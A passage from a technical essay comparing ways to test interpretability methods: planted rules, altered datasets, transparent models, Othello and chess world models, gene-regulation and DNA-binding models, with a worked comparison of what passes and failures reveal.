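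A tool's score on any benchmark of planted behaviors therefore depends on both the tool and the training recipe used to plant them. A tool that finds 90% of behaviors planted one way might find 10% of the same behaviors planted another way, and its rank among tools could change too. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models from many recipes, including distilled models, with the planted behavior equally strong in each.

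Pando is vulnerable to this problem because all 720 models come from one base model and one fine-tuning method. Zhong and colleagues varied the format of the training text, and the gradient-based tools generally stayed ahead, but the study did not vary the training objective or the base model. The training used for the InterpBench transformers may have made gradients unusually small, so a different training method could plausibly hurt the two tools that performed best.

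Pando's results should also be more stable across training recipes, though this is a guess until someone repeats the experiment with other recipes. Szablewski and colleagues mostly looked for the behavior while the model was discussing something else, so their tools had to detect traces left by training. In Pando, the tools are used while the model applies the rule. A gradient that measures the effect of price on the decision should reveal that price matters, however the model learned to use it. The answer key is valid whichever recipe is used, because the researchers measured which fields matter in each finished model.

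### Altering real data so that a feature must be used

Another way to plant a rule is to alter a real dataset and train a model on it as usual. Early versions did not always force the model to use the intended feature. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, trained image models on a crafted dataset in which the relative importance of features was meant to be known in advance. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object that a model can ignore an added object and use the background if both predict the label perfectly. In a similar dataset of dogs and birds, they found that a model could reach high accuracy from either the animal or the background alone.

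This is the problem of correlated predictors again, and Zhou and colleagues solve it by removing the competition. Take X-rays labelled as showing cancer or not:

1. Keep each label with probability *r* and flip it otherwise. A model that uses only the original image can now be right at most max(*r*, 1 − *r*) of the time.
2. Add a watermark to every image whose new label is "cancer".

With *r* = 0.7, no model's expected accuracy can exceed 70% without the watermark, so a model that scores 95% on a large test set must use it. With *r* = 0.5, the watermark is the only informative part of the image. Accuracy can also prove that a model uses an accounting variable, but researchers have to estimate the limit without that variable, whereas they set the limit for the watermark themselves.

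Zhou and colleagues applied this to photographs of similar bird species. They trained 100 models with *r* = 0.5 and one of five alterations, such as a watermark, blurring or a change of hue. In the 70 models with accuracy above 95%, a correct attribution method should give the altered region nearly all the credit. SHAP, the best of the five methods tested, gave it 69% on average, though the region covered 40% of the image. The methods were often better at detecting a watermark's presence than its absence. The answer key has to count both, since a model can also rely on a missing watermark, for example by predicting "no cancer" when the corner of the image is empty.

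Attention did worse. In beer reviews with random labels, the researchers changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Only these words could predict the label, and the model was right more than 97% of the time. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, kept the original labels and added examples that followed a planted rule. In one version, the order of two made-up words in a film review determined the label, and neither word predicted it alone. The added examples increased the size of the data by 20%, so the model still had to learn ordinary sentiment.

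Bastings and colleagues then checked that the models had learned the planted rule. On a test set where only that rule determined the label, every model scored at least 99.7%. Models trained on the original data scored 50%, which shows that nothing else in those texts predicts the label. When the researchers tested attribution methods on the models that had learned the rule, some of the most popular settings did poorly even on simple rules, while a method that others had dismissed as too simple worked very well on one type of network.

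Zhou and colleagues recommend using such altered data for a "dry run". Before analysing a real model, a researcher trains a similar one that must use a known feature and checks whether the planned method finds that feature. This seems like good advice for accounting, where a researcher could use the same firms, inputs and network as in the real analysis.

### Explaining a model with known coefficients

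A simpler option is to keep the data unchanged and use an interpretable model. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) applies LIME, SHAP and a permutation method to logistic regression and naive Bayes on 20 datasets. Both models calculate the log-odds of their prediction as a sum of one term per feature, and these terms serve as the correct importance scores.

This removes any doubt about what the model computes, even when the inputs are correlated, but we still have to choose a convention. For example, Altman's bankruptcy formula is a transparent model, and the table splits the 2.36 score of the invented firm from earlier in two ways.

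| Ratio | Weight × value | Weight × (value − average of surviving firms) |
|---|---|---|
| X1, working capital | 0.12 | −0.37 |
| X2, retained earnings | 0.28 | −0.22 |
| X3, operating profit | 0.26 | −0.23 |
| X4, market value | 0.60 | −0.89 |
| X5, sales | 1.10 | −0.80 |

In the formula's raw terms, sales is the most important ratio, and it raises the score. When the firm is compared with a typical survivor, market value matters most and every ratio lowers the score. SHAP measures contributions in the second way, so an answer key based on the raw terms would count a correct SHAP explanation as wrong.

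*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) makes the broader objection that success on a transparent model does not show that these methods work on the black boxes they were developed for. LIME, for example, fits a linear model to the predictions, so a linear model is the easiest possible test. Failing it would be strong evidence against LIME, but passing it mostly shows that the software works.

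### Training a network to compute Altman's score

A researcher could combine these ideas by training an opaque network on the financial ratios of real firms to predict each firm's Altman score instead of whether it went bankrupt. The target would follow a transparent formula that the researcher knows exactly, and the inputs would keep their natural correlations.

This approach has a precedent outside interpretability. *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (2026) keeps the real inputs of 13 datasets and replaces the outcomes with new ones generated from a chosen function plus noise.

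The inputs should also include ratios that resemble those in the formula but are not part of it. Real accounts have many such ratios. For example, one dataset described in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) contains three measures of profit divided by total assets. If the network can use any of these in place of Altman's X3, the test keeps the difficulty that Pando leaves out.

It also means that a good fit does not prove that the network has learned the formula. Suppose that X3 has a standard deviation of 0.10, so that its term in the formula, 3.3 · X3, has a variance of 0.109. If the similar ratios predict 95% of that variance, a network that uses them and ignores X3 has a mean squared error of only

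0.05 × 0.109 ≈ 0.005

With a variance of 4 for the whole score, the network's R² would be above 0.998.

The remedy is to test the network on decorrelated inputs. The researcher shuffles each ratio separately across firms, recalculates Altman's score for the new combinations, and compares it with the network's output. The substitutes for X3 now carry no information about it, so the same network's error rises to about 0.21, roughly 40 times as high. A network that has learned the formula still has almost no error.

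Ratios with a wide spread dominate overall accuracy on the shuffled data. In that same dataset, sales over total assets runs from 0.46 to 7.88 and can move Altman's score by 7.4 points, while retained earnings over total assets runs from −0.72 to 0.80 and can move it by only 2.1. The researcher should therefore also change one ratio at a time. Raising X3 by 0.10 should raise the output by 0.33, and raising one of its substitutes should leave the output unchanged.

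A network that follows the formula on real firms might still fail this check because it has never seen the combinations of ratios in shuffled firms. Adding some shuffled firms to the training data, much as Bastings and colleagues added synthetic examples, would teach the network to handle them and make the substitutes unreliable. The researcher would then apply the interpretability method to real firms, where the ratios are still correlated, and score it against the formula.

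Altman's weights are in finance textbooks, so an explainer could pass a test on a single network by repeating them. The researcher should therefore train other networks on altered versions of the formula, with some ratios missing and some signs reversed, and give the method no information about which version each network learned. Given the results of Szablewski and colleagues, it would also make sense to vary the type of network and the training procedure.

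Reversed signs are useful because a method can get the size of an effect right but its direction wrong. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 SAE features with the effects of steering those features. In the linear-probe experiment, SHAP's importance ranking had a correlation of 0.26 with the measured effects, but for direction the correlation was −0.05.

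This design gives a clear answer key for methods that score inputs. It is less helpful for methods that look for concepts inside the network, such as SAEs, particularly if the inputs are raw lines from the accounts. Four of Altman's five ratios are divided by total assets, so the formula can be rewritten as

Z = (1.2 · working capital + 1.4 · retained earnings + 3.3 · operating profit + 0.999 · sales) / total assets + 0.6 · market value / total liabilities

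Four of the ratios in Altman's score have the same denominator, so a network could add up their weighted numerators and divide once. It would compute the score exactly without calculating any of those four ratios, and an SAE that found no feature for them would be correct.

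## Natural domains with stronger checks

A network trained to compute Altman's score can be checked against a known formula, but only because that formula replaces the real outcome. In some other fields, researchers can keep the real task and still check a network against more than a list of known predictors. In a board game, anyone can work out the exact position from the moves. In cell biology, researchers can suppress one gene and measure which others change. Accounting allows neither kind of check, because annual accounts record only part of a firm's condition and researchers cannot make a random half of all firms double their inventory and then compare earnings.

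### Models trained on lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same color. The trapped discs then change color.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model learned to predict the next square from a list of the squares already played. It never received a board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers retrained the model without any games that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games, so memorized games cannot explain its accuracy.

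A short program can replay the moves and list every disc on the board, so researchers know the exact state at every step. They also know the ideal prediction, which gives every legal move the same probability.

A researcher can know the game completely and still not know how the model works. The board is not one of the model's inputs, just as force is not an input to the orbit transformer. Because the moves fully determine the board, a network could in principle predict directly from the moves without representing the board.

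### Reading the board from the model

Li and colleagues first used probes to look for the board. Nonlinear probes misread as few as 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% in an untrained network. Linear probes misread at least 20%, little better than in the untrained network, so the researchers concluded that the model stores the board in a nonlinear form.

The problem turned out to be how the discs were labeled. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found that linear probes were about 75% accurate at classifying a disc as black or white, but up to 99.5% accurate at classifying it as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The rules are the same for both players, so the model needs only the second label.

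Even a complete answer key can cause a false failure if it expresses a predictor differently from the network. For example, an earnings network might store inventory relative to sales or to the industry average. A probe for inventory in dollars could then fail even though the network relies on inventory.

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used the known board state to score SAEs. They trained more than 500 SAEs on Othello-GPT and more than 500 on a chess model of the same design. The chess model had learned from 16 million human games written as text, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", and predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time.

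For chess, they listed 768 properties of the form "there is a white knight on f3", one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. They then calculated two scores:

- *Coverage* takes the SAE feature that best detects each property, calculates its F1 score, and averages these over all properties.
- *Board reconstruction* first finds the properties that are true at least 95% of the time when a given feature is active. It then uses these features to fill in the board in new games, and calculates the F1 score of the result.

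| Score | SAE on an untrained model | Best SAE on the trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Coverage can be much lower than reconstruction because a feature may detect only some cases of a property. Suppose a feature is active only when there is a knight on f3 and a pawn on e4, and this covers 40% of the positions with a knight on f3. As a detector of the knight, the feature has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.4, so its F1 score is only 2 × 1 × 0.4 / (1 + 0.4), or 0.57. A few such features could together detect the knight every time.

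This test separates trained from untrained models by a large margin, which is an advantage because the automated interpretability scores that Heap and colleagues examined were often similar for both. Larger SAEs also had better board scores than smaller ones when the usual measures, which need no answer key, showed no difference.

These scores do not separate every pair of designs, however. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports no significant difference on them between Matryoshka SAEs and four other types. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) compared eight types with similar numbers of active features on Othello-GPT and found a wide spread in reconstruction scores, from 0.46 to 0.94. People also choose which properties to list. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues added strategic concepts for chess, such as pinned pieces, but an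 SAE gets no credit for a concept missing from the list.

More recent work has extended the finding to other models and to the rules of the game. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven types of language model on Othello and found that their internal representations were highly similar. The result is therefore unlikely to be specific to one network, though the similarity is not evidence that the models use these representations.

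Cao and colleagues looked for signs that a move had broken a rule. A linear probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.94. (AUROC is the same measure as the AUC used to score earnings forecasts, so 0.5 is chance.) They also tried a detector that needs no labels and measures how far the internal state moves from one turn to the next. Its AUROC was about 0.68 on the model's own states and 0.75 on the features of the best SAE. They leave the question of cause to future work.

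### Evidence that the models use the board

Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board to predict moves. They ran the model on part of a game, then adjusted its internal states until the probe decoded a board with one square changed. They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, and counted as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed. Over 1,000 cases, the model averaged 2.68 errors without the adjustment and 0.12 with it.

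In another 1,000 cases, the altered board could not arise in any legal game, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These cases are especially convincing because the model cannot be matching the board to a sequence of moves from training.

Later studies used simpler edits. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) describes changing a square by adding a single vector to each layer's state. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) reports a similar test in which the researcher deleted one piece from the chess model's internal board. Without the edit, only 41% of the model's moves were legal on the board without that piece, and the illegal ones were usually moves of the missing piece. The edit raised the share of legal moves to 92%.

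Patching chess and Othello networks provides better evidence than most patching experiments, because the rules determine exactly which moves become legal and the researcher can check that the output changed in the right way. A patch in the implied volatility network could show only that the forecast changed, because nobody knows what the forecast should be if past skew were different.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes the usual account as two steps, in which the model updates its internal representation of the board and then uses it to work out the legal moves. Hazineh and colleagues found evidence of this order. Edits to the representation worked best in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, although probes were most accurate in those last two layers. The model has probably already used the board by then, so probes can still read the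 information but it no longer affects the output.

Hazineh and colleagues also trained a single-layer model. It made legal moves about 95% of the time and encoded the board, but editing that encoding did not change its predictions. They conclude that the model does not use the encoding. They may be right, but if they made the edit after the model's single layer, only the final readout remained, so the edit may have come too late to affect a computation inside that layer.

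A successful edit can also leave doubt about what the edited direction represents. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained models on a mixture of ordinary Othello and variants with different rules, including one in which trapped discs disappear. They edited the models' representation of the board in one game using directions from a probe trained on the other, and this worked nearly as well as using the matching probe. The models apparently share one representation across games, so an edit with the "ordinary Othello" probe would succeed even though the label is too narrow. Similarly, a direction labeled "inventory" in an earnings network might change the forecast because it represents working capital in general.

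Whether a model uses the board also depends on its training data. Cao and colleagues describe earlier work by Vafa and others on a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. This model predicted a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal moves, most of its games became invalid. Premise 2 can therefore fail even for a variable that researchers can compute exactly.

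### Attention and gene regulation

Cells in the same body have nearly the same genes but differ in how active each gene is. Some genes produce *transcription factors*, proteins that attach to DNA and raise or lower the activity of other genes. If two genes tend to be active in the same cells, one may regulate the other, or a third may regulate both.

Experiments can separate these cases. Researchers use CRISPR interference to reduce the activity of one chosen gene (a *knockdown*) and measure how the activity of other genes changes. The effect may pass through several intermediate genes, but it starts from a known cause.

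*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) used knockdowns to evaluate Geneformer and scGPT, two transformers each trained on the gene activity of about 30 million cells or more. Some researchers treat strong attention from one gene to another as a sign of regulation.

Attention in Geneformer partly matched what biologists already know. In one late layer, it had an AUROC of 0.75 for identifying links listed in TRRUST, a database of transcription factors and the genes they regulate. Attention would therefore have done reasonably well on a test that checked only for known links.

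Kendiukhov then asked whether attention predicts which genes change after a knockdown. The main data cover 2,024 knockdowns in K562, a leukemia cell line, and Kendiukhov repeated the analysis in RPE1, a retinal cell line. The baselines are three simple statistics for each gene: its average activity, its variance, and how often the measurement detects no activity.

| Predictor of which genes change | AUROC in K562 | AUROC in RPE1 |
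|---|---|---|
| Geneformer's attention | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Correlation between the two genes | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Each simple statistic alone | 0.81 to 0.88 | 0.80 to 0.87 |
| The three statistics together | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| The three statistics plus attention | 0.895 | 0.942 |

The simple statistics have the same values whichever gene the researchers knock down, so they cannot show which gene regulates which. They probably predict well because some genes change in response to almost anything, or because their changes are easier to detect. This makes the statistics a good null baseline, and attention scored well below it. Adding attention to the three statistics changed the AUROC by −0.0004 in K562 and +0.0001 in RPE1.

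In RPE1, attention clearly beat correlation but did not beat average activity or variance. Without those last two baselines, the result would look like evidence that Geneformer had learned something about regulation. When Kendiukhov compared only genes with similar statistics, attention's AUROC fell to 0.568 and correlation's to 0.561, so attention's lead mostly disappeared. In a further K562 experiment that raised gene activity instead of lowering it, attention did worse than correlation, 0.55 against 0.65.

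Kendiukhov also used residualisation to remove the part of the attention scores that gene activity could predict. In K562, attention's AUROC for the known links in TRRUST fell from 0.66 to 0.54, a loss of about 76% of its above-chance signal, while correlation kept about 91%. The size of the loss may depend on the method, because Kendiukhov reports elsewhere in the paper that 97% of attention's match with TRRUST remained after adjusting for gene activity. A linear regression explained 3% of the variation in the attention scores and a more flexible model explained 23%, which could account for the difference between the two results.

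In the final test, Kendiukhov removed some of Geneformer's 324 attention heads, the separate units that compute attention, and measured again how well attention predicted knockdown effects.

| Heads removed | AUROC in K562 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.704 | – |
| The 50 that best match TRRUST | 0.701 | 0.10 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 | < 10⁻⁸ |

Removing the 50 heads that look most like known biology did no significant harm, while removing 20 random heads did small but significant harm. Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads make no causal contribution to predicting knockdown effects.

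This conclusion goes further than the experiment allows, because the AUROC measures how informative the attention scores are, not what the model outputs. Removing heads that matched TRRUST changed the output 23 times as much as removing the same number of random heads, so by the usual definition the model does use the matching heads.

The AUROC may also have stayed the same because of the layer in which it was measured. The baseline of 0.704 is the score for attention in layer 13. If Kendiukhov measured every condition in that layer, removing heads from later layers could not have affected the result, which would explain why removing every head in layer 14 left the AUROC exactly unchanged. This would matter because the match with known biology is strongest in late layers. The ablation also covers only Geneformer, because scGPT has no equivalent way to switch off heads.

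The strongest part of the study is the comparison with simple statistics, which shows that these attention scores are poor predictors of what a knockdown will change. It does not show whether the failure comes from the method or the model. Both models learned to predict gene activity from other gene activity, and knowing which genes are active together may be enough for that. If that is all they learned, a sound method would find no regulation. Kendiukhov also acknowledges that the study lacked a decisive positive control, a case with known regulation that the procedure could be shown to recover.

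### SAEs in the same models

Kendiukhov's companion study, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, looks for regulation in the internal states instead of attention. It found 82,525 active SAE features in Geneformer and 24,527 in scGPT. For each feature, it checked whether the 20 genes that activated the feature most shared an entry in standard biological databases. Depending on the model and layer, between 29% and 59% of features significantly matched an entry such as cell division or DNA repair.

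Some of these features also affect the output. Kendiukhov removed 50 well-annotated Geneformer features one at a time. In the median case, predictions for genes under the feature's label changed 2.36 times as much as predictions for other genes. In scGPT the ratio was 0.98, which would suggest no specific effect, but the original gene activity values were missing, so Kendiukhov had to set them all to 1.

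Features responded to knockdowns, but rarely in a way that reflected regulation. Of 100 knockdowns, 92 changed at least one feature. For 48 transcription factors with known targets, the features that changed were linked to those targets in only 3 cases. With SAEs trained on cells from several tissues, the number rose to 5, but none of the original 3 was among them. If each test had a 5% false alarm rate, chance alone would produce two or three successes, so neither result is much better than chance.

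Kendiukhov takes this as evidence that the limitation lies in Geneformer and not in the SAEs. The multi-tissue comparison rules out the SAEs' narrow training data as the cause, but other explanations remain. All the SAEs had the same dictionary size and the same number of active features, and TRRUST contains only a fraction of the true links. Half the features could also match a database even if the model had learned only which genes are active together, since genes that share a function are often active together.

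Researchers can also test a single explanation with an experiment. *Toward trustworthy virtual cells*, a review of models that simulate cells, warns that attribution can credit genes that only correlate with the true cause. It describes one success, in which SHAP scores pointed to the gene AKR1C3 as a cause of drug resistance and a knockdown supported this. The experiment is good evidence about the gene but weaker evidence that SHAP was faithful to the model, because a method can identify a real cause that the model did not use.

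### Finding binding sites in DNA

Biologists know both which genes many transcription factors regulate and where those factors bind to DNA. Each factor recognizes a short pattern of DNA letters called a *motif*. A model can learn to predict whether a factor binds to a stretch of DNA, and researchers can check whether an attribution method highlights the motif.

Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, ran this test with five factors, three DNA models and five attribution methods. They used more than 88,000 sequences with experimentally supported motif positions. In each sequence, they found the stretch of the motif's length with the highest total attribution and measured its overlap with the real motif. For CTCF, the median overlap was above 0.5 with every method. For SP1 and TBP, all five methods failed almost completely. Zhou, Huang and Li suggest that the overall mix of letters in the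 surrounding DNA confounded the explanations. They also surveyed 3,575 genomics papers that used interpretability methods and found that only 2.81% checked the results with laboratory experiments.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, reanalyzed the same five factors with their own models, and their reanalysis is a better guide to how such a test should work. They first calculated the overlap that an uninformative method would achieve. For a motif of length *L* in a window of *N* letters, the expected overlap with a randomly placed stretch is

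L / (N − L + 1)

CTCF's motif has 19 letters and the window has 512, which gives 19/494, or 0.038. Motifs cluster near the middle of the windows, so Han and Kim used a somewhat higher chance level that takes position into account. They then rescaled each score so that chance is 0 and perfect recovery is 1:

adjusted score = (overlap − chance) / (1 − chance)

They also trained simple models that count short DNA fragments and ignore how they are arranged. The last column shows how much higher the full network's AUC was than that of the best simple model.

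| Factor | Overlap | Chance | Adjusted score | Network's lead over fragment counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 0.586 | 0.070 | 0.555 | 0.319 |
| GATA1 | 0.502 | 0.044 | 0.479 | 0.240 |
| MAX | 0.339 | 0.036 | 0.314 | 0.202 |
| TBP | 0.013 | 0.053 | −0.042 | 0.095 |
| SP1 | 0.009 | 0.048 | −0.041 | 0.094 |

Attribution found nothing for the two factors where fragment counts worked almost as well as the full network. Han and Kim conclude that for these factors "there is nothing for it to find", because the networks do not need the motif. If they are right, this result is not a failure of the attribution methods.

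The pattern is persuasive, though it covers only five factors, and a network that does not need the motif might still use it. Han and Kim's other evidence is mixed. TBP's network scored random DNA higher on average than real binding sites (0.983 against 0.745). But MAX's network scored random DNA nearly as high as real sites (0.861 against 0.873), yet attribution recovered MAX's motif well above chance. Random DNA is unlike anything in the training data, so the networks' outputs for it may mean little.

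Reynolds and Pan avoid part of this uncertainty by adding known causes to natural data. In *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics* (2025), they trained networks to predict height from more than half a million genetic variants in about 300,000 people. They inserted artificial variants with known effects, including some that mattered only in combination, and tested whether four attribution methods found them. To measure false alarms, they also added an equal number of decoys with no effect. As with any planted rule, a missed variant counts against the method only if the network learned to use it.

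### How accounting compares

| Domain | Completeness of knowledge | Interventions on the real system | Confounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | The rules and the position are known exactly | Anyone can set up any position | The moves determine the board, but edits to impossible boards break the link |
| Gene regulation | Databases contain a fraction of the true links | Researchers can change one gene at a time | Strong, and simple gene statistics predict most effects |
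| DNA binding | Many motif positions are known, other signals less so | Researchers can change individual letters | Weak for some factors and strong for others |
| Accounting | Broad groups of predictors are well supported, individual ratios less so | Almost none | Strong, with many exact identities |

Gene regulation is closest to accounting in the first and last columns. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) uses simulated cells because complete maps of gene regulation are generally unavailable for real knockdown data. The domain's big advantage is that a knockdown can show that a plausible explanation is wrong about the cell. But a knockdown changes the cell, not the model, so it improves knowledge of the outcome process without adding support for premise 2.

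A good natural domain for testing an interpretability method therefore needs a task that a model cannot do well without the known variable. Researchers can check this before running the method by training simpler models that lack the variable, as Han and Kim did. They also need to be able to change the variable inside the model and know what the new output should be, which so far only the board games allow. Finally, they need a baseline, such as a gene's variance, that contains no information about the specific case.

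Accounting could meet these requirements with a different task. A list of transactions fully determines a balance sheet, much as a list of moves determines the position in a board game. A researcher could train a transformer on invented transactions to predict whether the next payment would overdraw the firm's cash account. A short program would calculate the true cash, inventory and debt at every step, and randomizing the transactions would keep these balances from moving together as they do in real firms. If a method appeared to find the model's record of cash, the researcher could raise that record by $40 and check whether the smallest payment that the model predicts would cause an overdraft also rises by $40. The task would no longer forecast real earnings, but its answers would be as exact as in Othello.

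## How much a pass or a failure tells us in each kind of test

Testing a method on a network trained on invented transactions would let us check its answers exactly, but would not show how well the method works on a real earnings forecast. The other tests involve similar trade-offs. The table compares the tests on four points, the last of which is whether an explainer (a method or whoever interprets its output) could get the answer right without examining the model.

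| Kind of test | Certainty of the right answer | Resemblance to models in use | Control over correlation | Could an explainer guess the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism built into the weights | Exact, apart from the scoring convention | Low, since each small network has one task | Full | Only if the mechanism is a published one |
| Rule trained into a language model | High, if researchers measure the finished model | Fairly high, though the training is unusual | Full in Pando, where the fields vary independently | Not if the rules are random |
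| Known formula computed from real accounts | High, if the network also follows the formula on shuffled ratios | High for forecasting networks | Partial, since real correlations remain in the test itself | Yes for Altman's formula, no for altered versions |
| Board game | Exact for the position, lower for how the model uses it | Moderate, since the transformers are small and know one game | Partial, since researchers can edit one square | The idea of a board, but not the position |
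| Real forecast with established predictors | Low, since the list describes the data | Very high | Almost none | Yes |

The high ratings for certainty depend on checks. For example, a model might follow a planted rule only when a prompt is worded like its training examples. *How to train your model organism* (2026), which reuses Pando's car-purchase rules, checks for this by querying its models with a template that was not used in training.

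### The value of a pass

How much we learn from a pass depends on how often unsound methods pass. Suppose we test 200 methods, half of them sound, on an accounting task whose answer key is a list of textbook ratios. Of the 100 sound methods, 80 identify the textbook ratios and pass. The other 20 fail because they correctly identify correlated substitutes that the model used instead. Of the 100 unsound methods, 70 also pass, because they rely on common knowledge about what predicts earnings. So 80 of the 150 methods that pass are sound, and a pass raises the probability that a method is sound from 50% to only 53%.

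Now suppose the researcher trains the model so that the textbook answer is wrong. If 70 of the sound methods and 5 of the unsound ones report correctly what this model uses, a pass raises the probability to 70/75, or 93%. The general rule is

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of sound methods / pass rate of unsound methods)

| | Textbook model | Off-textbook model |
|---|---|---|
| Sound methods that pass | 80% | 70% |
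| Unsound methods that pass | 70% | 5% |
| Probability of soundness after a pass | 53% | 93% |
| Probability of soundness after a failure | 40% | 24% |

About 20 independent passes on textbook models would provide as much evidence as one pass on an off-textbook model. In practice even 20 would not be enough, because an explainer that recites the textbook would pass every time, so the passes would not be independent.

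Lenient scoring makes the textbook test even weaker. If the researcher accepts any ratio from the right group, the pass rates might rise to 95% and 93%, and we would learn almost nothing from a pass. This could happen in practice. In the implied-volatility study, all five recurring concepts were standard in option pricing, but only one passed the patching test on its own.

These rates are invented, but researchers can estimate real ones. They can give the test to an explainer with no access to the model to see how often common knowledge is enough to pass. The 5% rate depends on the assumption that unsound methods rely on the textbook. If the researcher changed the outcomes in the training data so that the textbook answer is wrong, a procedure that only correlates ratios with outcomes could find the new answer without examining the model.

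### Synthetic tests against natural ones

The main argument for synthetic tests is that a failure tells us a lot about a method, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accordingly call SynthSAEBench a "controlled lower-bound test". Suppose that 99% of sound methods and 60% of unsound ones pass an easy synthetic test. If a method is equally likely to be sound or unsound beforehand, a pass raises the probability that it is sound to only 62%, while a failure lowers it to 2%. Researchers can also find out why a method failed by changing one property of the data at a time.

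Someone who prefers natural domains can reply that this depends on the 99% figure. If something artificial about the model makes a fifth of sound methods fail, a method that fails still has a 33% chance of being sound. The very small gradients in the InterpBench transformers might cause such failures in methods that rely on gradients. Lee, Wong and colleagues also say that XAI-Units does not try to replicate real-world conditions, and *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* presents its results as a complement to tests on real applications.

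Natural domains are useful tests because they contain difficulties nobody thought to simulate. Real accounts, for example, include mergers, restatements, missing entries and ratios that share a denominator. A method that works on simulated firms but fails on these difficulties is no use to an auditor.

The counterargument is that real data are difficult but don't come with a known answer. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, calls two common substitutes for an answer circular: checking whether methods agree with one another, and asking experts whether an explanation is plausible. Both can reward methods for agreeing when they are all wrong.

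This reply is right about textbook lists, but it doesn't rule out natural data. A researcher can train a network on real accounts, then measure its reliance on each ratio by changing the ratio and rerunning the network. These measurements provide an answer key that describes the model, though the key depends on which changes the researcher decides to count. The data also keep their natural correlations. Measuring reliance directly makes the interpretability method redundant for that network, but the test can still help researchers decide whether to trust the method on models where direct measurement is impractical, such as those with many thousands of inputs.

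### Whether different tests rank methods the same way

The choice of test would matter less if the same methods did best on every kind. The evidence so far suggests they don't, though some of it is weaker than it looks.

Selbæk and Hammer found the clearest reversal between synthetic and real data. SHAP did worse than partial dependence plots on all five synthetic designs with independent features, by an average of 0.005 in R², but better on 12 of 13 real datasets. They prove that when features are independent, the sum of a model's partial dependence curves is the best possible summary that treats each feature separately, so SHAP could not have done better on those designs. The proof also suggests that the reversal comes from correlation between features, not from synthetic data as such, so a simulation with correlated features might produce the same ranking as real data.

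Katakam compared five attribution methods on three synthetic tasks and two real datasets. One, AGOP-IxG, is Katakam's own method, which adjusts gradients to emphasise the directions that matter most across the training data. On the synthetic tasks, each method's score was the rank correlation between its importances and the correct ones. On the real datasets, Katakam replaced the inputs that a method ranked highest with their averages, retrained the network and measured how far accuracy fell. The table gives each method's rank, where 1 is best.

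| Method | Linear | Sparse | Interactions | Income data | Credit-card default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| SHAP | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Input times gradient | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| LIME | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

AGOP-IxG drops from first place to last on the income data, but the methods' average accuracy over the removals there ranged only from 78.8% to 80.1%. The rank correlation between the two real datasets is −0.5, and between the linear task and the credit data it is 0.7, but with only five methods, figures like these are mostly noise. The credit data are a poor test in any case, because about 78% of the clients did not default, so the network's original accuracy of 77.4% was no better than predicting that nobody would.

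The synthetic scores are weak for a different reason. They take the correct importances from the rule that generated the data, not from the trained network. On the sparse and interaction tasks, the network fitted its training data perfectly, including random errors in the labels, so it may have relied on inputs that the rule ignores. On the sparse task, SHAP gave 41% of its credit to such inputs and AGOP-IxG gave 24%. Katakam counts the lower figure as better, but AGOP-IxG may have given too little credit to inputs that the network used.

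In circuit discovery, methods' scores on a known circuit had a rank correlation of about 0 with their scores on GPT-2. Leaving out exact patching, which Mueller and colleagues ran on fewer examples, raises that correlation to about 0.35, but it also raises the correlation between two ordinary models, GPT-2 and Qwen, from about 0.47 to 0.89. Methods therefore seem to rank differently on the known circuit than on ordinary models. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, since methods can be scored on recovering the true connections only when the circuit is known.

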